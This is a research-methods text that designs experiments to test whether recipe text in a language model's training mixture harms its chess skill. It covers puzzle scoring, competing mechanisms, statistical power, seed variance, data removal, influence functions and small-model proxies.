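Chess puzzles test whether a model can find good moves as well as whether it knows the rules. Bhaskar and colleagues used 1,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 609 to 2905, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. QUEEN's first move was not a mistake in 91.6% of the puzzles, but its whole line was free of mistakes in only 68.8%. An experiment should record both scores, because a first move can be right by luck or habit.

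The models in this experiment take a game's moves as input, so each puzzle must include the moves that led up to it, and the training data must not contain that game. Middlegame positions are then new to the model. In a sample of 100 games that Karvonen's model played, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn. A trial run can help choose puzzles that the chess-only model solves about 80% of the time, since scores near 0 or 100% hide differences between models.

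### Telling the mechanisms apart

If the recipes lower the scores, each of the five mechanisms predicts something different about the harm:

| Mechanism | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Harm falls as models grow, and rare openings suffer more than the basic rules |
| Conflicting updates | Recipe gradients oppose chess gradients while chess is falling behind |
| Shared dimensions | Errors gather in positions whose concepts have overlapping directions |
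| Wrong associations | A clearer cue restores the score without any training |
| Order of learning | Harm appears mainly when recipes come last, and brief retraining removes much of it |

If unrelated text harms larger models less, limited capacity is only one possible cause. Larger models are also wider, so their concepts need to overlap less, and opposing gradients do them less harm. Varying the unrelated text helps separate these explanations. Ordinary recipes contain more that is worth storing than shuffled ones, and random strings contain almost nothing. If capacity is the cause, ordinary recipes should do the most harm and random strings the least. If random strings do as much harm as recipes, the more likely causes are noisy gradients and the share of each training step taken up by unrelated text.

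To test for conflicting updates, researchers can use saved copies of the model to measure the chess and recipe gradients on large samples of text. They can then multiply the dot product of the two gradients by the step size and add up the results over training to estimate how much the recipes lowered the chess loss. If opposing gradients caused the harm, the total should be negative and roughly match the size of the observed gap, apart from the effects of curvature and Adam.

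Chess makes it fairly easy to look for overlapping directions. Karvonen trained linear classifiers to read the contents of each square from his model's activations, and the best got 99.6% of the squares right. These classifiers also provide a direction for each piece on each square. One can use those directions to calculate Lu and colleagues' interference score for every test position, then check whether the recipes raised it and whether new errors occur mostly where it is high. If the classifiers still find the right pieces in a position where the model makes an illegal move, the model has represented the board correctly and the error arises at a later stage.

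Karvonen also found a case of a skill that was present but unused. When games began with 20 random moves, his larger model won only 16.7% of them against the weakest Stockfish. When he shifted its activations in the direction that distinguishes strong players' games from weak players' games, it won 43.2%. On a normal board, the same shift raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. A likely explanation is that the random moves looked like beginners' play, so the model continued the game as a beginner would. In the recipe experiment, the heading that online games carry, with the players' names and high ratings, could serve as a cue for strong play. A better cue may help any model, so the heading has to help the recipe model more than the chess-only one. If it closes the gap between them, the recipes led to wrong associations.

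A separate test should check whether words with two meanings contribute to the harm. Bhaskar and colleagues gave QUEEN new tokens for the squares and pieces, partly because "bishop" and "knight" mean other things outside chess. If the recipes harm models with such tokens less than models without them, shared wording is part of the cause.

The 75 runs mix chess and recipes throughout, so they can't show much about the effect of training order. To test that, researchers would train the finished chess-only models on recipes and then briefly on chess again. A quick recovery alone would be weak evidence that the models had retained the skill, because models that never had a skill can also learn it quickly. Marosi and Antal's models that had never learned to answer a check learned to do so with less than 1% of the chess text that a new model needs (or up to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted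 training). Models that had learned the skill and lost it needed 5 to 20 times less text than that. Some recovered it even without examples of answering a check. After the skill had been deliberately trained out of them, 12 steps on other chess positions brought their share of legal replies, relative to moves that leave the king in check, back to 81–91%, while models that had never had the skill hardly improved. The retrained models therefore need to be compared with models that never learned the skill.

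The group should also learn a false rule for comparison. Marosi and Antal made one by swapping the labels of the moves that answer a check. New models learned the false rule about as fast as the true one, but models trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the false rule as the true one. So these models had a head start on the true rule in particular, rather than a general ability to learn quickly.

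### How many questions and how many seeds

Suppose the chess-only model solves 80% of the puzzles and the recipes cost it 2 points. The number of independent questions that each model must answer is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true scores, 0.80 and 0.78. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power). This gives

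*n* = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1716) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

Using 0.16 for both models gives the rounder figure of 6,300. Each game should supply only one position, because positions from the same game are not independent questions.

Smaller tests can easily miss such a drop. In Oji and colleagues' study, the English model's accuracy on English facts fell from 55.2% to 52.6% after training on Persian. The hypothesis predicts this kind of loss, but the difference is only 13 of 500 facts. If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 questions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3 points.

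Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If training on recipes turns 6% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, about 2,000 questions are enough to detect the 2-point drop in accuracy.

Full games are a more expensive test. Kolasani and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of an Elo rating, the typical size of its chance error:

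SE = 1 / √(Σ *E*ᵢ(1 − *E*ᵢ) · (ln 10 / 400)²)

*E*ᵢ is the expected score in game *i*. For 32 games against equal opponents, the standard error is 61 Elo points, so the 95% range is about 120 points either way. A drop from 80% to 78% against one opponent is about 20 points, and detecting it would take nearly 5,000 games per model against equal opponents.

None of these numbers allow for differences between seeds. Two models with different starting weights can end up with different skills even if they see the same text, and more questions can't average that out. If *s* is the standard deviation between seeds and *m* the number of seeds per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

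√((2/*m*) · (*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*))

The table applies this to five seeds and 6,500 questions per model, treating all the models as independent:

| Spread between seeds, *s* (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) | Chance of detecting a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 27% |

With a spread of 2 points, even a million questions would reduce the standard error only to 1.26, and the experiment would need about 18 seeds per condition. Using the same seeds in every condition should help, because comparing models within each seed removes the effect of a lucky start. But the effect itself can vary. When Marosi and Antal withheld 70% of the statements about capital cities from two models with 7 billion weights, the size of the effect differed between the seeds by 0.31 on the scale of log odds. Near a score of 80%, that is about 5 percentage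 points. (Those two seeds also differed in the order of the data.)

The experiment has four kinds of added text and three sizes, which makes 12 comparisons with training on chess alone. If none of the text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, such as puzzle scores with and without recipes, averaged over the three sizes.

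### Removing text instead of adding it

Seventy-five training runs are practical for small models but not for large ones. An approach that needs less compute is to remove the recipes from an existing training collection and train once more on what remains. The new model also sees less text in total, so the comparison needs a control model trained on the same collection with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed.

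Such a control worked well in Oji and colleagues' study. Removing all sentences about the subjects of the 500 facts shortened the Persian text by 8.5% and lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 32.4%. When they instead removed 7.8% at random, but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer, accuracy was 47.2%. The fall therefore came from the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text. In chess, Marosi and Antal likewise found that leaving out nine-tenths of the answers to checks delayed the skill considerably, while leaving out as many random moves made no difference.

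A test for harm would have to keep the chess games when removing text at random. If chess then improves more without recipes than without an equal amount of other text, recipes are worse for chess than the average non-chess text in the collection. The comparison doesn't show whether all the other text together does harm, since both models still train on most of it. It may also miss small effects, because recipes are a tiny share of the web. Such studies usually train only one model per condition, so they can't measure how much results vary between random seeds.

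### Estimating the effect of each document

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one document were missing, without training another model. For a collection of *n* documents, removing document *z* changes the loss on chess by approximately

(1/*n*) · *g*_chessᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_z

The two *g* terms are the gradients of the loss on chess and on the document, and *H* describes how the total training loss curves around the finished weights. A negative result means the model would be better at chess without the document. The formula resembles the dot product of the two gradients, but *H*⁻¹ also accounts for the loss curving more sharply in some directions than in others, and for the model settling at new weights after the document is removed.

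For a model with 50 million weights, *H* has 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and doesn't account for when the model saw the document. Adding up effects over the course of training, as Wang, Mittal and colleagues did with the Pile, accounts for timing but does not remove the other approximations.

A greater difficulty for this hypothesis is that the estimate holds only for small changes, and removing a whole subject is a large one. For example, a model might have a single weight *w*, a chess loss of ½ · *w*² and a recipe loss of ½ · (*w* − 1)². If recipes make up 90% of the mixture, training ends at *w* = 0.9, where the chess loss is 0.405. Training without recipes would bring the chess loss to zero, but adding up the estimated influence of all the recipes predicts an improvement of only 0.081, a fifth of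 the true value. For the same reason, the method can't predict a threshold at which a model suddenly begins to learn a domain.

The gradients may also reflect an answer's form more than its subject, as Kim and colleagues found. A numbered recipe might then seem to affect numbered chess moves just because both are lists. Influence scores are more useful for choosing which texts to test than for deciding whether those texts do harm. To test for harm, researchers can retrain the model once without the worst-scoring texts and once without an equal number of randomly chosen texts, then compare the two models' skill.

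### Several experiments in one training run

Another way to reduce the compute needed is to carry out several experiments in one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten while training a model with about 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The experiments covered subjects such as memorisation, invented facts and mathematical reasoning, and together changed 1.8% of the training text. Five of them repeated earlier studies and produced the same patterns.

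The approach is valid only if the experiments don't affect each other, which is what a test of the hypothesis should find out. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model and trained it for a few steps with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the text. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeated the process for each one. They found no significant links among their own experiments, but they did find clear links among ordinary tests. For instance, training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder one by 6.2 points.

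Such a grid could quickly test for interference, with recipes as one intervention and chess as one outcome. But a few steps at 1% can show only immediate effects, not whether years' worth of recipes would gradually displace the model's chess skill.

The finished model also provides some evidence on the hypothesis. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, while a model trained without the experiments scored 55.51%, a gap that could easily be chance. A large amount of odd text, including random strings and poisoned examples, therefore did little or no damage to general skills at this share of the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that the method is unsuitable for experiments that change a large part of the data or that target similar skills, so a mixture of nine parts recipes to one part chess would need its own training runs.

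One of their techniques could give a useful measure of harm. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how well the model knew certain invented facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared in later training. Running this program while training two models, one with recipes in its training text and one without, would show how many extra repetitions the recipes make necessary.

### Small models as stand-ins

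Researchers often test a mixture on small models and assume that a large one will respond the same way. This can work well. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used models with as few as 125 million weights to estimate which texts would help on two language tests, then trained a 760-million-weight model on the best ones. Whichever model had selected the texts, the larger model did much better than when it was trained on randomly chosen text. The benefit began to shrink only when the small model's compute fell to a quarter of the large one's.

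Marosi and Antal measured how much thinning out the examples of a skill delayed it in models with 60 million to 1 billion weights, then used this to forecast the delay in models with 7 billion. For six skills, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.058 in units of loss. They measured the delay by how far the loss on other text had fallen when the skill appeared, which removes most of the difference between small and large models. They also had a larger model trained on all the data as a starting point for the forecasts.

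These successes concern data that supports a skill. Harm from other text may be harder to predict. Because of the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, a test on a small model may show that recipes ruin chess skill, even when a larger model can learn both. A test on a small model can also miss harm that a larger model would suffer. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's runs, only models with at least 546 million weights learned to solve longer maths problems. A test of interference on their model with 179 million weights would have found no harm, because that model had no such skill to lose.

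The chess-only version of the smallest model should already perform well above chance. Three model sizes can show whether the harm shrinks as models grow, but they are too few to locate a threshold. If the results change sharply between two sizes, the researchers should test a size in between before extending the trend to larger models.

### What would refute the hypothesis

Failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that unrelated text is harmless. If scores fall by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.71, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.1, and a 2-point loss might matter. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a loss is negligible, for example half a point. The result counts against the hypothesis of harm if the whole interval excludes any larger loss. With five seeds and a half-point threshold, this requires a standard error of about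 0.2, so scores must vary very little between seeds or the experiment needs more seeds.

Researchers must also show that the experiment could have detected harm. They can do this with a few extra runs using text known to do damage, such as chess games full of illegal moves. If these games clearly lower the scores while recipes leave them within half a point at every size, on both rare and common openings, recipes don't harm chess under these conditions. One such result refutes the claim that unrelated text always does harm, but refuting the weaker claim that some unrelated text harms some skills would take similar results for many subjects, mixing ratios and sizes.

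Many other outcomes would limit the hypothesis without refuting it:

- If harm occurs at 10 million weights but not at 250 million, the hypothesis holds for models that are small for their task.
- If extra passes through the games remove it, recipes make chess more expensive to learn but don't prevent a model from learning it.
- If a game heading removes it, the model has the skill and needs a better prompt.
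- If it appears only when the recipes come last, the problem is forgetting, and mixing in some chess should help.
- If shuffled recipes and random strings do as much harm as real recipes, the content of the recipes isn't the cause.

The hypothesis would have the strongest support if real recipes lowered the best score the models ever reach, by a similar amount at all three sizes and with every cue. Even then, the next step would be to repeat the experiment with models of several billion weights and with chess making up far less than a tenth of the text, because any narrow subject has a much smaller share in ordinary pretraining.
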